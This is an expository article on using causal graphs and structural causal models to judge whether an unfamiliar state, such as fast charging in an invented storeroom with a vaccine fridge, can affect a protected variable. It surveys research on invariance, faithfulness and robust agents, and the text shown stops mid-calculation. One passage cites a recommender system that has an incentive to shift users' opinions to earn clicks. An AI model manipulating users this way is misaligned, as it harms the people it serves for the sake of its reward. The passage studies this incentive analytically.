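# Using causal structure to judge whether an unfamiliar state can affect protected variables

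## The question, and the causal terms it needs

A causal model is a mathematical model of the cause-and-effect relations within a system. It records which quantities depend directly on which others, and we can use it to work out what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. The field dates back to statistical work in the 1920s, especially by the American biologist Sewall Wright. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), computer science, econometrics, epidemiology and philosophy have contributed since.

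Causal models can help judge situations on which nobody has data. Many automated systems act on a model learned from past records. Sooner or later, such a system predicts or enters a *novel state*, one unlike those in the data it learned from. Someone must then determine whether that state could change a *protected variable*, a quantity that the system must not change or must keep within stated limits. The records alone cannot settle this, because they contain nothing like the new state. Knowing how the parts of the system affect one another may settle it, if that knowledge is correct and still applies.

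### A storeroom with one circuit

In a simple invented case, a robot charges its battery in a storeroom. The charger shares an electrical circuit with a fridge full of vaccines, which have to stay between 2 °C and 8 °C. A breaker cuts power to the whole circuit when the load goes above 20 A. The fridge compressor draws 6 A. The robot has only charged slowly, at 4 A, so the load has stayed at 10 A and the breaker has never tripped. The charger also has a fast setting of 16 A, which nobody has used. Fast charging would bring the load to 22 A and trip the breaker. The fridge would then lose power and warm to room temperature.

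| Variable | Direct causes | Slow charging (all logged data) | Fast charging (the novel state) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, charger current | none in the model | 4 A | 16 A |
| L, circuit load | C | 10 A | 22 A |
| W, fridge power | L | on | off |
| R, room temperature | none in the model | about 20 °C | about 20 °C |
| T, fridge temperature (protected) | W and R | about 5 °C | rises to about 20 °C |
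| M, reading of a thermometer in the hall | R | about 20 °C | about 20 °C |

The causal graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, is C → L → W → T, together with R → T and R → M. Fast charging does change the protected variable, by about 15 °C.

In the storeroom, the breaker trips at once at any load above 20 A and stays off, and the compressor draws a constant 6 A. Both are idealisations. A real breaker also responds to how long an overload lasts, and might carry 22 A for a good while. A real compressor switches on and off, and draws a surge at each start. L has to mean the current that the two appliances demand. If it meant the current that actually flows, a tripped breaker would bring it back to zero, and the graph would need another arrow from W back to L, which would make a loop.

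### Four questions that come apart

Whether a state is strange and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. The second includes whether the state can affect the protected variable, whether it will, and whether the system has any reason to make it do so.

Novelty concerns only the state and the data, but it can still be hard to establish. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, examined common detectors, which use either the confidence of a classifier trained on familiar data or the internal features it computes for an input. These detectors measure whether the classifier is unsure of a label or whether the features are atypical, not whether the input comes from a different distribution. In one test, they trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A feature-based detector scored 0.537 at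 telling the dogs from the familiar images, where 0.5 is chance, because classifying the training images had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Li and colleagues also distinguish a shift in distribution from an outlier, which is a rare point that may still belong to the old distribution. For example, an unusually hot day in the storeroom is an outlier, while the fast setting is a shift.

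Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar states would not show whether a state affects the fridge. If someone hangs a lamp over the hall thermometer, M climbs to 40 °C, a reading found nowhere in the log, but nothing happens to the vaccines. An ordinary warm afternoon is familiar, but it changes T slightly.

Whether a state *can* affect the protected variable is a question about structure. Is there any route by which a change in C could reach T, under some setting of everything else? The graph shows one, through L and W. It shows none from M. (Some routes are open only in certain states: the link from L to W does nothing while the load is far below 20 A. Local causal graphs, which keep only the links active in one particular state, are a way of handling this.)

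Whether the state *will* affect the protected variable depends on amounts. Charging at 10 A would be as unprecedented as charging at 16 A and would use the same route, but the total load would be 16 A and the fridge would keep running. The threshold is a charging current of 14 A, which can't be worked out from the arrows without the breaker's rating and the compressor's draw. The structural question is attractive for safety work because a sound answer of "cannot" makes these numbers unnecessary, although after an answer of "can" they all still have to be found.

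*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term *instrumental control incentive* for the case where an agent can influence what it is rewarded for through some variable. The paper's example is a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts can change a user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift opinions. If the robot in the storeroom is rewarded for a full battery, it has no comparable incentive to warm the fridge, since warm vaccines do not charge batteries. But the vaccines still spoil if the fridge warms as a by-product of the robot's actions. An analysis of incentives therefore cannot replace an analysis of effects, because an agent can do just as much damage without an incentive to cause it.

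### Mechanisms and interventions

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed by a function of its direct causes and a noise term. The noise term stands for whatever influences on that variable the model leaves out. The function is the variable's *mechanism*. For the storeroom, with numbers chosen for convenience, the mechanisms are these:

```
C := 4 + noise
L := C + 6
W := on if L ≤ 20, otherwise off
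R := 20 + noise
M := R
T := 5 + 0.1 × (R − 20) + noise   if W is on
     R                            if W is off
```

The sign ":=" means that the right-hand side produces the left. The noise terms average zero, and the one for C amounts to a few tenths of an ampere. The thermostat corrects for most of any change in room temperature, but a tenth still reaches the fridge.

In such a model, an arrow from X to Y means that Y depends on X. Makhija (2026) defines dependence in *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator*: Y depends on X if, for some setting of the noise, Y's mechanism returns different values for two complete assignments that differ only in X. One such pair is enough, even if it lies far from the data. The difference between 10 A and 22 A therefore justifies the arrow from L to W, even though W never changed in the log. Makhija also allows graphs with more arrows than the mechanisms use.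 In those graphs, an arrow shows only that a dependence is possible, but a missing arrow still rules one out.

Every mechanism also depends on background conditions that the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates structural models with a gas grill, where the flame level equals the gas level multiplied by 1 if someone has pressed the igniter and by 0 if not. The equation leaves out oxygen, but it holds only when there is enough of it. A novel state could violate such a condition while every variable in the model kept a familiar value.

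An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside, replacing its mechanism and leaving the others unchanged. On the grill, someone might pour on kerosene and light it, fixing the flame at "low" regardless of the knob setting. The meat then comes out rare, but the gas level doesn't change, because an intervention can affect only variables downstream of the one it sets. On the graph, intervening on a variable means deleting the arrows that point into it. Makhija gives a computer-checked proof that replacing the mechanism and deleting the arrows leave the same dependencies. In the storeroom model, fast charging is the intervention do(C = 16). The first line becomes C := 16, the other lines stay the same, and working through them in order gives L = 22, W off, and T equal to R.

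A *directed path* is a chain of arrows from one variable to another, all pointing forward, such as C → L → W → T. The variable at the end is a *descendant* of the one at the start, so T is a descendant of C. M and T are also connected, by M ← R → T, but these arrows do not all point the same way, and T is not a descendant of M. Makhija shows that an intervention has no effect on an outcome if no directed path leads to it from the variable intervened on. The usual path test relies on this result.

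The converse fails, since a variable can have a directed path to another without affecting it. In Makhija's counterexample, A, B and Y are on/off variables. B copies A, and Y is on when A and B differ. Two directed paths lead from A to Y, but Y never comes on because B always matches A.

### Seeing a value and setting it

Let P be the protected variable and X any other variable. P is correlated with X if E[P | X = x], the average of P among recorded cases where X happened to equal x, varies with x. X affects P if E[P | do(X = x)], the average of P when an intervention sets X to x, differs between at least two values of x.

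The two come apart whenever something else drives both variables. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Causality and Semantic Separation*, give the example of students who drink more coffee and have lower grades because a heavy course load causes both. In the storeroom the hall thermometer plays the part of the coffee. On days when M reads 25 °C the room is at 25 °C, and so

E[T | M = 25] = 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5 °C.

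If someone warms the thermometer by hand until it reads 25 °C, the line M := R drops out of the model, R keeps its usual average of 20 °C, and

E[T | do(M = 25)] = 5 °C.

The thermometer reading M predicts the fridge temperature T well but has no influence on it. A monitor that raised an alarm over every variable correlated with T would therefore raise needless alarms over M.

The opposite error, missing a real effect, is worse for safety. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) describes a model where a hidden variable U influences V₁ with strength a and V₂ with strength b, while V₁ influences V₂ with strength c. With V₁ scaled to have variance 1, V₂ changes by ab + c for each unit of V₁ in the records, but by c when someone intervenes on V₁. If a = 0.5, b = 2 and c = −1, the observed slope is zero, so the two variables look unrelated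 in the records even though raising V₁ by one unit lowers V₂ by one.

An intervention can affect a variable without changing its average. An action that warmed the fridge by 5 °C on half of all days and cooled it by 5 °C on the other half would leave E[T | do(X = x)] unchanged but still spoil the vaccines. For a protected variable P, it is safer to hold every noise term fixed and check whether the intervention changes P under any of their possible values.

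### Support and faithfulness

The storeroom's log is no help with fast charging because 16 A is well outside the *support* of C, which is a narrow band around 4 A. Support is the range of states and values that the data cover. *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2023) uses the formal definition, in which a value belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it, however small, has positive probability. The thermometer's problem does not arise here, because nothing in the model causes both C and T. Seeing the charger at 4 A and setting it to 4 A therefore have the same implications for T.

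Saengkyongam and colleagues proved that two structural causal models can match in expected outcome at every observed value of an action but differ under interventions beyond those values. For example, if the storeroom had a 32 A breaker instead of a 20 A one, every log entry would be the same, but do(C = 16) would be harmless. Someone could tell the two storerooms apart by reading the breaker's rating, but not by analyzing the log.

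Standard statistical tools still give an answer outside the support because they have built-in assumptions about how a function continues there. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (2024), which tries to make such assumptions explicit, points out that ensembles of decision trees continue a function as a constant beyond the data, while some other methods continue it as a straight line. Given enough of the storeroom's log, both would predict a fridge temperature of about 5 °C under fast charging.

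The last term is *faithfulness*, the assumption that every statistical independence in the data reflects d-separation in the graph (a graph test for which variables must be independent), not effects that cancel out. Researchers who try to learn a graph from data rely heavily on this assumption because it lets them infer that variables are not linked when they find no dependence between them. A well-known violation, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) credits to Hesslow, concerns birth control pills. The pills affect the risk of thrombosis directly, and they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis. If the two effects cancel out, pill-taking and thrombosis are independent in the data.

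The usual defence is that an exact balance would be a coincidence of probability zero, which is true for models whose strengths vary smoothly. But as Soares and colleagues object, a near-balance is less improbable, and no finite sample can distinguish it from an exact one.

Control systems such as thermostats produce this balance by design, because they exist to cancel outside influences on one quantity. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple controller for 1,000 seconds. The controlled quantity had a correlation of 0.043 with the disturbance and 0.002 with the controller's output. Both correlations were too small to distinguish from zero, although each pair has a direct causal link. The disturbance and the output have no direct link, yet their correlation was −0.999. Neither more data nor a small change in the settings would remove this mismatch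 between correlation and direct causation. Kennaway's systems contain feedback loops, which the storeroom graph avoids by folding the thermostat into the mechanism for T, but the same problem can arise there. With a better thermostat, the factor of 0.1 would shrink towards zero, and the link from R to T would disappear from the log. The link would still exist, because once the power fails, R alone determines how warm the vaccines get.

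C and T are also independent in the log, because the breaker leaves the power on at every load recorded there, including 9.7 A and 10.3 A. This independence involves no cancellation or controller. Anyone who learned the graph from this log and assumed faithfulness would leave out the path from the charger to the fridge.

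## Why causal knowledge should hold in states never observed

We cannot learn what fast charging does from the storeroom's log, but the structural causal model still gives the right answer, assuming that the breaker and the fridge keep working as before when someone turns the charger up. Economists, statisticians and machine learning researchers have all relied on some form of this assumption, and most of the field's guarantees depend on it.

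### Separate mechanisms

The argument rests on two claims. The first is that a system's mechanisms are separate from one another, so replacing the breaker with a different type doesn't change the thermostat. The second is that a new situation usually alters only a few mechanisms. Fast charging, for example, alters only the line that sets C. If both claims hold, a model that describes each mechanism separately needs correcting only where the change occurred. A predictor built from correlations doesn't describe mechanisms separately, so a change anywhere in the system can make its predictions wrong.

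Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, trace the idea to econometrics and a 1944 work by the economist Trygve Haavelmo. Structural equations are *autonomous* if replacing one of them leaves the others unchanged. An economist needs this property to keep using an equation fitted under one tax regime after the taxes have changed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls much the same property *modularity*.

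Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf (2023), in *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models*, state the version common in machine learning, the principle of *independent causal mechanisms*. In a causal model without loops, the joint probability of all the variables is a product with one factor for each variable:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

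Under the principle, a change in one factor neither changes the others nor gives any information about them. A joint distribution also factorises in other orders, but then one physical change can alter several factors. Suppose someone hangs a lamp over the hall thermometer. In the causal order, with one factor for R and one for M given R, only the factor for M given R changes. In the reverse order, the factor for M changes because readings go up, and the factor for R given M changes because a high reading no longer indicates a warm room.

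*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2015) gives a physical reason to expect causal knowledge to hold in states never observed. A causal mechanism is a property of the world and does not change with its inputs. This reason does not apply to a predictor that runs from an effect back to its cause, or between two effects of a common cause. In the storeroom, the formula 5 + 0.1 × (M − 20) fits the logged fridge temperatures. With the lamp on, M is 40 °C and the formula gives 7 °C, though the fridge is still at 5 °C. The same formula with R in place of M still gives the correct temperature.

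Both claims are postulates, and either can fail. A lightning strike could damage the charger, the breaker and the thermostat at once, leaving very little of the model valid. The benefit may also depend on which mechanism changes. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) compared how quickly models relearn a system of two variables, X → Y, after an intervention. The causal model was faster by a large factor when the intervention was on the cause, X.

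### The smallest worst-case error

Statisticians have turned the argument into a theorem about prediction. Let Y be the quantity to predict and X the variables available for predicting it, and suppose that

Y = f(X) + ε,

where f uses only the direct causes of Y, and the noise ε averages zero and has variance σ². Interventions may do anything to X but must leave this equation alone. The causal predictor f(X) then misses only by the noise, so its mean squared error is σ² under every intervention.

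Now take any other predictor, g. At least one possible intervention sets X without regard to the noise, for instance by drawing its values at random. Under that intervention the error of g is

E[(Y − g(X))²] = σ² + E[(f(X) − g(X))²],

which cannot be less than σ². The worst case for g is therefore at least as bad as the worst case for f. In the usual term, f is *minimax*: it has the smallest worst-case error. For the formula based on M, the second term is 4 (in squared degrees) when the lamp pushes the reading to 40 °C, and it has no upper limit.

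Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, prove that the result holds even when a hidden variable influences both X and Y, provided that at least one of the possible interventions cuts the link between X and the hidden variable. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) suggests using the result as a definition for linear models, where the causal coefficients are defined as those that minimise a certain worst-case error.

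The smallest worst-case error may still be large, and in ordinary conditions a non-causal predictor is often better. A symptom can predict a disease more accurately than the causes of the disease do, as long as the link between disease and symptom is stable. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a case in which one predictor is an effect of Y and the strength of that link varies randomly between settings. If the strength averages zero, a predictor fitted to all the pooled data has a higher average error than the causal one. If the average isn't zero, this is true only when the strength varies enough.

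Limits on the interventions also weaken the case for f. Christiansen and colleagues show that other predictors can outperform it when the possible shifts are bounded. But such a predictor depends on a correct list of those shifts, and a shift missing from the list can make it perform worse than f. Since nobody can list novel states in advance with much confidence, the worst-case criterion seems reasonable for them.

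Each assumption of the theorem rules out something that could happen in the storeroom. One assumption is that the predictor includes every direct cause of Y. Peters and colleagues warn that leaving one out, or using an indirect cause in its place, can destroy the invariance. Suppose an analyst predicts T from R but leaves out W, the power. The formula holds on every day in the log, warm or cold, so it passes any invariance test that can be run on the log. But when the breaker trips, its prediction is off by 15 °C.

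The theorem also requires that interventions leave the mechanism of Y unchanged. If someone wedges the fridge door open, T rises although neither the power nor the room has changed, and the theorem does not apply. This gap matters when Y is a protected variable, because some of the most dangerous states act on Y directly.

Finally, the relation between Y and its direct causes must be the same in the new setting as in the old. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress that no amount of training data can test this, because it concerns a setting from which there are no data. They believe that no useful guarantee is possible without an assumption of this kind.

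### Absent arrows and unknown curves

The theorem ranks f against its alternatives on the assumption that f is known everywhere, but data can determine f only within their support. If the breaker is invariant, it follows the same function at 22 A as at 10 A, but invariance alone does not determine that function's value at 22 A.

Christiansen and colleagues show that if the interventions they study keep X inside its support, and the data determine f there, then data from the old setting are enough to come as close as one likes to the smallest worst-case error. If the interventions push X beyond the support, the same holds provided that any two candidate functions that agree on the support also agree everywhere else. They prove that this extra condition is also necessary when the set of candidates is flexible enough. Straight lines satisfy it, since two points fix a line. Their own method,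 NILE, satisfies it by continuing the function as a straight line beyond the data. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming linear relations throughout.

Breakers do not satisfy it, since the log fits a 20 A and a 32 A breaker equally well. An analyst could have the right graph, include every direct cause and be correct that the breaker and the fridge work as before, yet wrongly predict that the fridge will stay cold under fast charging by extending the breaker's flat response in a straight line. This does not contradict the minimax theorem, because the analyst's function matches the true one on the support and departs from it at 22 A.

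An absent arrow does not have this problem, and much of the value of causal graphs for safety comes from this difference. If there is truly no arrow from X to Y, X is not an input to Y's mechanism at any value, so there is no curve to extend. For example, the fridge is not affected by a reading of 40 °C on the hall thermometer, or by any other reading, and we can know this without data on those readings.

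The arrow from M to T must truly be absent, and the lack of a pattern in the data cannot by itself establish that, as the link from L to W showed. Knowing that no wire runs from the thermometer to the fridge is better evidence. The novel state must also change only what the analyst believes it changes. A lamp strong enough to heat the hall raises R as well as M, and the warmth reaches the fridge through R → T, so the lamp can affect the vaccines even though there is still no arrow from M to T.

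For the arrows that do exist, modularity lets us fill in the curve with data from elsewhere. Guo and colleagues observe that each factor in the product above can come from a different dataset, as long as every variable appears in some dataset together with its direct causes. For example, the manufacturer may have tested the breaker at 22 A on a bench, and staff may have recorded the fridge warming to room temperature after they unplugged it to defrost it. Together these records imply that fast charging will warm the vaccines, although nobody has seen it happen, because each mechanism has been observed in the relevant range and only the combination is new.

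This works only if the breaker on the bench behaves like the one in the storeroom. It also fails when no dataset contains a variable together with all its direct causes. Guo and colleagues prove that two predictors can then agree on everything the datasets share and still differ by any amount. With stronger assumptions about the noise and the causes, the errors left over in one dataset can provide some information about how the missing cause acts.

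### What a robust agent must have learned

The argument so far has been that causal knowledge leads to good performance in new conditions. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a converse in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*. In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes a decision and receives a utility. Its *regret* is how far its expected utility falls short of the best achievable. The shifts they consider are *local interventions* and random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as "set it to 3" or "add 2".

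Suppose the agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift. Then anyone who knows the utility function and the agent's policy under each shift can reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything upstream of the utility. The error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and the model is exact when δ is zero.

The reconstruction relies on finding the points where the agent switches decisions. Ceriscioli and Mohan give a small example in a 2025 workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*. A and B are binary variables, and the agent earns 1 if its decision equals A and 0 otherwise. Under do(B = 0), A is 0 with an unknown probability p, and the agent chooses 0. Under do(A = 1), it chooses 1. If do(B = 0) is applied with probability q and do(A = 1) the rest of the time, choosing 0 earns qp on average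 and choosing 1 earns 1 − qp, so an optimal agent switches at q = 1/(2p).

In the example, the agent switches at q = 5/7, which gives p = 0.7. The same procedure with do(B = 1) gives a probability of 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so B must be a cause of A, and we can infer both this causal link and its strength from the agent's choices.

*summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives an intuition for why this extends to the whole model. To keep its utility high under every disturbance, an agent has to account for how utility depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on upstream.

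The theorem establishes that a causal model is necessary for this kind of robustness. Richens and Everitt also prove that such a model is sufficient for finding low-regret policies. Neither result implies that an agent can obtain the model from limited data, and Richens and Everitt note that learning it is impossible if the training data do not determine it. Perhaps the most useful consequence of the theorem is that an agent in that position cannot be robust to every shift. An agent trained only on the storeroom's log, for example, has no basis for choosing correctly under both possible breaker ratings.

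Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent is told which shift has occurred. This strengthens their claim that causal knowledge is necessary, because adapting to an unknown shift is harder and so requires at least as much knowledge. In practice, however, a robot is rarely told. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) handles unknown shifts by having the planner keep a joint probability over the state of the world and the shift that produced it. (A POMDP is a standard model of planning when the agent cannot see the full state.) The best achievable value, as a function of those probabilities, keeps the shape that standard planning methods rely on. But this framework represents shifts as interventions on a causal model, so the planner must already have that model.

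The theorem has some gaps when the goal is to protect a particular variable. When δ is above zero, the reconstructed graph may leave out weak causal links. The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. One exception is a variable that changes the spread of an outcome but not its average, and a change in spread can be enough to spoil vaccines. Finally, the model covers only variables upstream of the utility. If the robot's utility is a full battery, the breaker is upstream because a trip also stops the charging, but the fridge temperature is not, so a robot could meet the theorem's conditions and still have no information about the vaccines.

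The original proof is also limited to *unmediated* decisions, where the agent's choice does not influence any part of the environment that affects its utility. Classifying an image is usually unmediated, but charging a battery through a shared circuit is not. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to mediated decisions. The workshop version requires an agent that is optimal under every shift and leaves bounded regret to later work. It also assumes that the experimenter already knows which variables the decision acts on directly and how those variables respond. In the storeroom, the experimenter would need to know the first link of the path from the charger to the fridge before starting the analysis.

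Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. Each goal consists of up to n subgoals in sequence, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. The agent's policy then determines P to within

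√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the bound is 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the bound rises to about 0.14, so even a rather unreliable agent must contain a fairly accurate model of its environment if it can handle long goals. An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes need not contain one. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its policy.

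Because the goals can refer to any part of the state, this result can cover the fridge, which the earlier one did not. But it provides less causal knowledge, because transition probabilities generally do not determine which way a causal arrow runs between two variables at the same time step. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments takes strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals in the same one.

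The guarantee is also weak for rare events. With P = 0.01, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error bound is about 0.02, twice the event's probability, so an agent could satisfy the bound while treating the event as impossible. The proof also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and that every state can be reached from every other. Spoiled vaccines do not recover, so the theorem does not apply to an environment that includes them.

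## How causal models have done on unfamiliar data

If the minimax theorem's assumptions hold, a causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error. The evidence on how often they hold in practice is mixed. Predictors restricted to causal features have done badly on real tabular data. Models that learn which variables affect which have done well in simulated worlds, though on a rather favourable test.

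### Sixteen tasks with real data

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, compared causal and ordinary predictors on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is divided into several domains, and a model trained on some of them is tested on another. In one task, for example, the model predicts whether a person has been diagnosed with diabetes, and the domains are racial groups.

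Nastl and Hardt sorted the features by hand, using published research and a medical practitioner's advice. They called a feature *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. For diabetes, they chose education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set, *arguably causal*, adds features whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs both ways. This set includes obesity and exercise, because a diagnosis can also change how people live. High blood pressure is *anti-causal*, meaning an effect of diabetes.

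| Task | All features | Arguably causal (including causal) | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained tree ensembles, neural networks and methods designed for shifting data on each set of features, about 42,000 models in all for the main results. In all 16 tasks, the models with every feature had the highest accuracy, within error bars, in both the familiar domains and the new one. Models with the arguably causal features also did better than models with only the causal features in all 16. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone.

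Nastl and Hardt also found that causal models' accuracy was generally no more stable when the domain changed. Models that used every feature lost significantly less accuracy than the causal models in seven tasks. The causal models lost less only in predicting hospital mortality, where they gave the most common answer for every patient, so that result is not evidence of a stable mechanism.

The most surprising result came from the five tasks with anti-causal features. On their own, these features were no better than a constant prediction in the familiar domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. But adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

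Since sorting features by hand can introduce mistakes, Nastl and Hardt also tried dropping single features and drew 500 random feature subsets for each task. Almost no subset significantly outperformed the full set. The few exceptions were all in a task about whether a student answers a question correctly. They all left out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly.

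### A dispute about why the causal features lost

Nastl and Hardt conclude that the theory's assumptions are unlikely to hold in data of this kind, though they do not claim to have refuted the theory. They also conclude that advocates of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods succeed. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked for the assumptions that had failed. For three datasets with the largest gaps between the two kinds of predictor (income, public health coverage and voting), they examined Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of *concept shift*, a change between domains in how a feature relates to the target.

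Many of the features labelled causal were among those that had shifted most. These included place of birth and race in the income data, and age and difficulties with memory or sight in the health coverage data. Many non-causal features had barely shifted, so a model that used all the features could draw on stable ones that the causal model left out.

A causal mechanism is supposed to stay the same across domains, so Machlanski and colleagues infer that the causal labels were wrong or that hidden variables influenced the outcome. Even a correctly labelled cause can seem to shift if the data leave out another cause, as when room temperature is recorded but the fridge's power supply is not. Nastl and Hardt suggest that causal effects themselves may vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for instance, improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

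Machlanski and colleagues also built an artificial dataset where the result reverses. They generated the target y from a causal feature x and a list of other features r:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise, with noise of variance 1.

The number a and the list b are fixed, and s controls the shift. Two linear models were trained on data with s = 1: a causal model that uses only x, and a model that uses both x and r. The model with both features did better when tested at s = 1, but the causal model did better at s = −1.

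We can work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that x and r are independent and average zero, that b · r has variance v, and that both models have learned their coefficients exactly. Then the mean squared errors are:

- causal feature only: 1 + s²v
- every feature: 1 + (1 − s)²v

With v = 1, the causal model's error is 2 at both s = 1 and s = −1, while the other model's error is 1 at s = 1 and 5 at s = −1. The errors are equal at s = ½, so the causal model does better only once the relation between r and y has lost more than half its strength. In Nastl and Hardt's synthetic experiments, causal features also come out ahead only after a strong shift.

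The experiment shows the value of stable features, but it leaves open whether causes are the stable ones. Its formula computes y from both x and r, so if we read it as a mechanism, r is also a cause of y, and its effect changes sign. The feature x was safer because its coefficient stayed fixed.

Nastl and Hardt have good evidence that choosing features by their causal role is a poor way to gain accuracy under shifts of ordinary size, but they have little evidence about extreme shifts. They point out that if the domains contain the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best predictor in one domain is also the best in the others. The storeroom's log contains no cases of fast charging, so this explanation gives no reason to expect the best predictor on the log to also be the best for fast charging.

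The reply by Machlanski and colleagues makes it plausible that the theorem's conditions failed in three datasets, but it does not show that a better choice of causal features would have predicted best. The argument also risks circularity, because if every feature that shifts must have been mislabelled or confounded, no benchmark could count against causal prediction. The diagnosis also came after the new domains had been measured, while someone judging a novel state has to decide beforehand which relations will hold.

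Neither side tested whether intervening on a variable with no path to the target leaves the target unchanged. They disagree about which variables predict well, and the hall thermometer predicts well without affecting the fridge.

### Training for invariance

Besides choosing features by hand, researchers can use the theory by training a model on several domains and pushing it towards relations that are the same in all of them. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) looks for a representation of the features for which a single classifier is best in every training domain. Risk Extrapolation (REx) penalises differences in error between the training domains.

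Eight of Nastl and Hardt's tasks had enough training domains to try such methods, but the methods did not improve on standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight. Nastl and Hardt also cite an image benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which no method designed for new domains systematically outperformed ordinary training, which minimises the average error. The exceptions so far include some more promising results on photographs of wild animals and on hospital mortality after a change of clinical information system.

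Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*. The guarantees for these methods assume very numerous or diverse training domains, or some knowledge of the target domain. With only a few domains, nobody can check whether a relation that looks invariant really is. The model must also be the best available predictor in every training domain, and its internal representation must keep all the information about the causal factors. Training for invariance can undermine both requirements. Vuong and colleagues argue that combining several models, or averaging their weights, helps to preserve the causal information. This may be why methods that do so have outperformed ordinary training by a large margin.

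Their analysis also assumes *causal support*, which means that the training domains together cover every value of the causal factors. They cite earlier work showing that without overlap in the causal factors, success in new domains is impossible even in a simple linear setting. The storeroom's log doesn't meet this assumption because it covers only slow charging. More storerooms would not help if their robots had also charged slowly. A model trained on all of them could drop the power supply W from its representation without performing worse in training, because W is always on.

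### One test for each arrow

*Dynamics models* predict a system's next state from its current state and the action taken, so they are closer to judging what a robot's action will do than models that predict a label from a row of features. An ordinary, or *dense*, dynamics model uses every current variable to predict the next value of every variable. If a room has two doors and a clock, the prediction for the first door can go wrong just because the clock shows a time that was not in the training data.

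Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, introduced a method that tries to keep only the real dependencies. To decide whether a variable x affects the next value y′ of another variable, Causal Dynamics Learning compares two predictions of y′. One uses the action a and the whole current state s, and the other uses the same information without x. The method then computes the average gain from including x:

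I = E[ log( p(y′ | a, s) / p(y′ | a, s without x) ) ]

The method draws an arrow from x to y′ if the *conditional mutual information* between them exceeds a small threshold. It tests whether the action directly affects y′ in the same way, by comparing results with and without the action.

One test per arrow is enough because the order in time determines the arrow's direction, and holding all the other current variables fixed blocks indirect routes and common causes. The proof assumes that the model includes every relevant state variable, that the next state depends only on the present one, that each variable depends on its own previous value, and that no variable affects another within the same time step. Under these assumptions, if the test finds a dependence, the arrow must be real. But a claim of safety requires the converse, that there is no arrow when the test finds no dependence. This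 inference requires faithfulness and data from conditions in which the arrow could have had an effect.

Wang and colleagues use the arrows to sort the variables into three groups. *Controllable* variables are descendants of the action. *Action-relevant* variables influence a controllable variable but are not controllable themselves. The rest are *action-irrelevant*, and the method drops them before planning. In the true storeroom graph, if the action sets the charger current C, the load L, the power W and the fridge temperature T are controllable. R is action-relevant because it affects T, and the hall thermometer M is action-irrelevant. The robot can affect any protected variable that is controllable.

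The same sorting fails badly on a graph learned from the storeroom's log. W shows no dependence on L in the log, so the method draws no arrow between them. The sorting then classes L as the only controllable variable and W, R, T and M as irrelevant, so the robot plans its charging with a model that leaves out the fridge.

A few overloads in the log might not be enough to prevent this. Suppose that overloads happened at random in one transition out of a thousand, that nothing else in the state predicted them, and that the breaker tripped every time. For a link of this kind, with q the share of overloads,

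I = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) ≈ 0.008 for q = 0.001.

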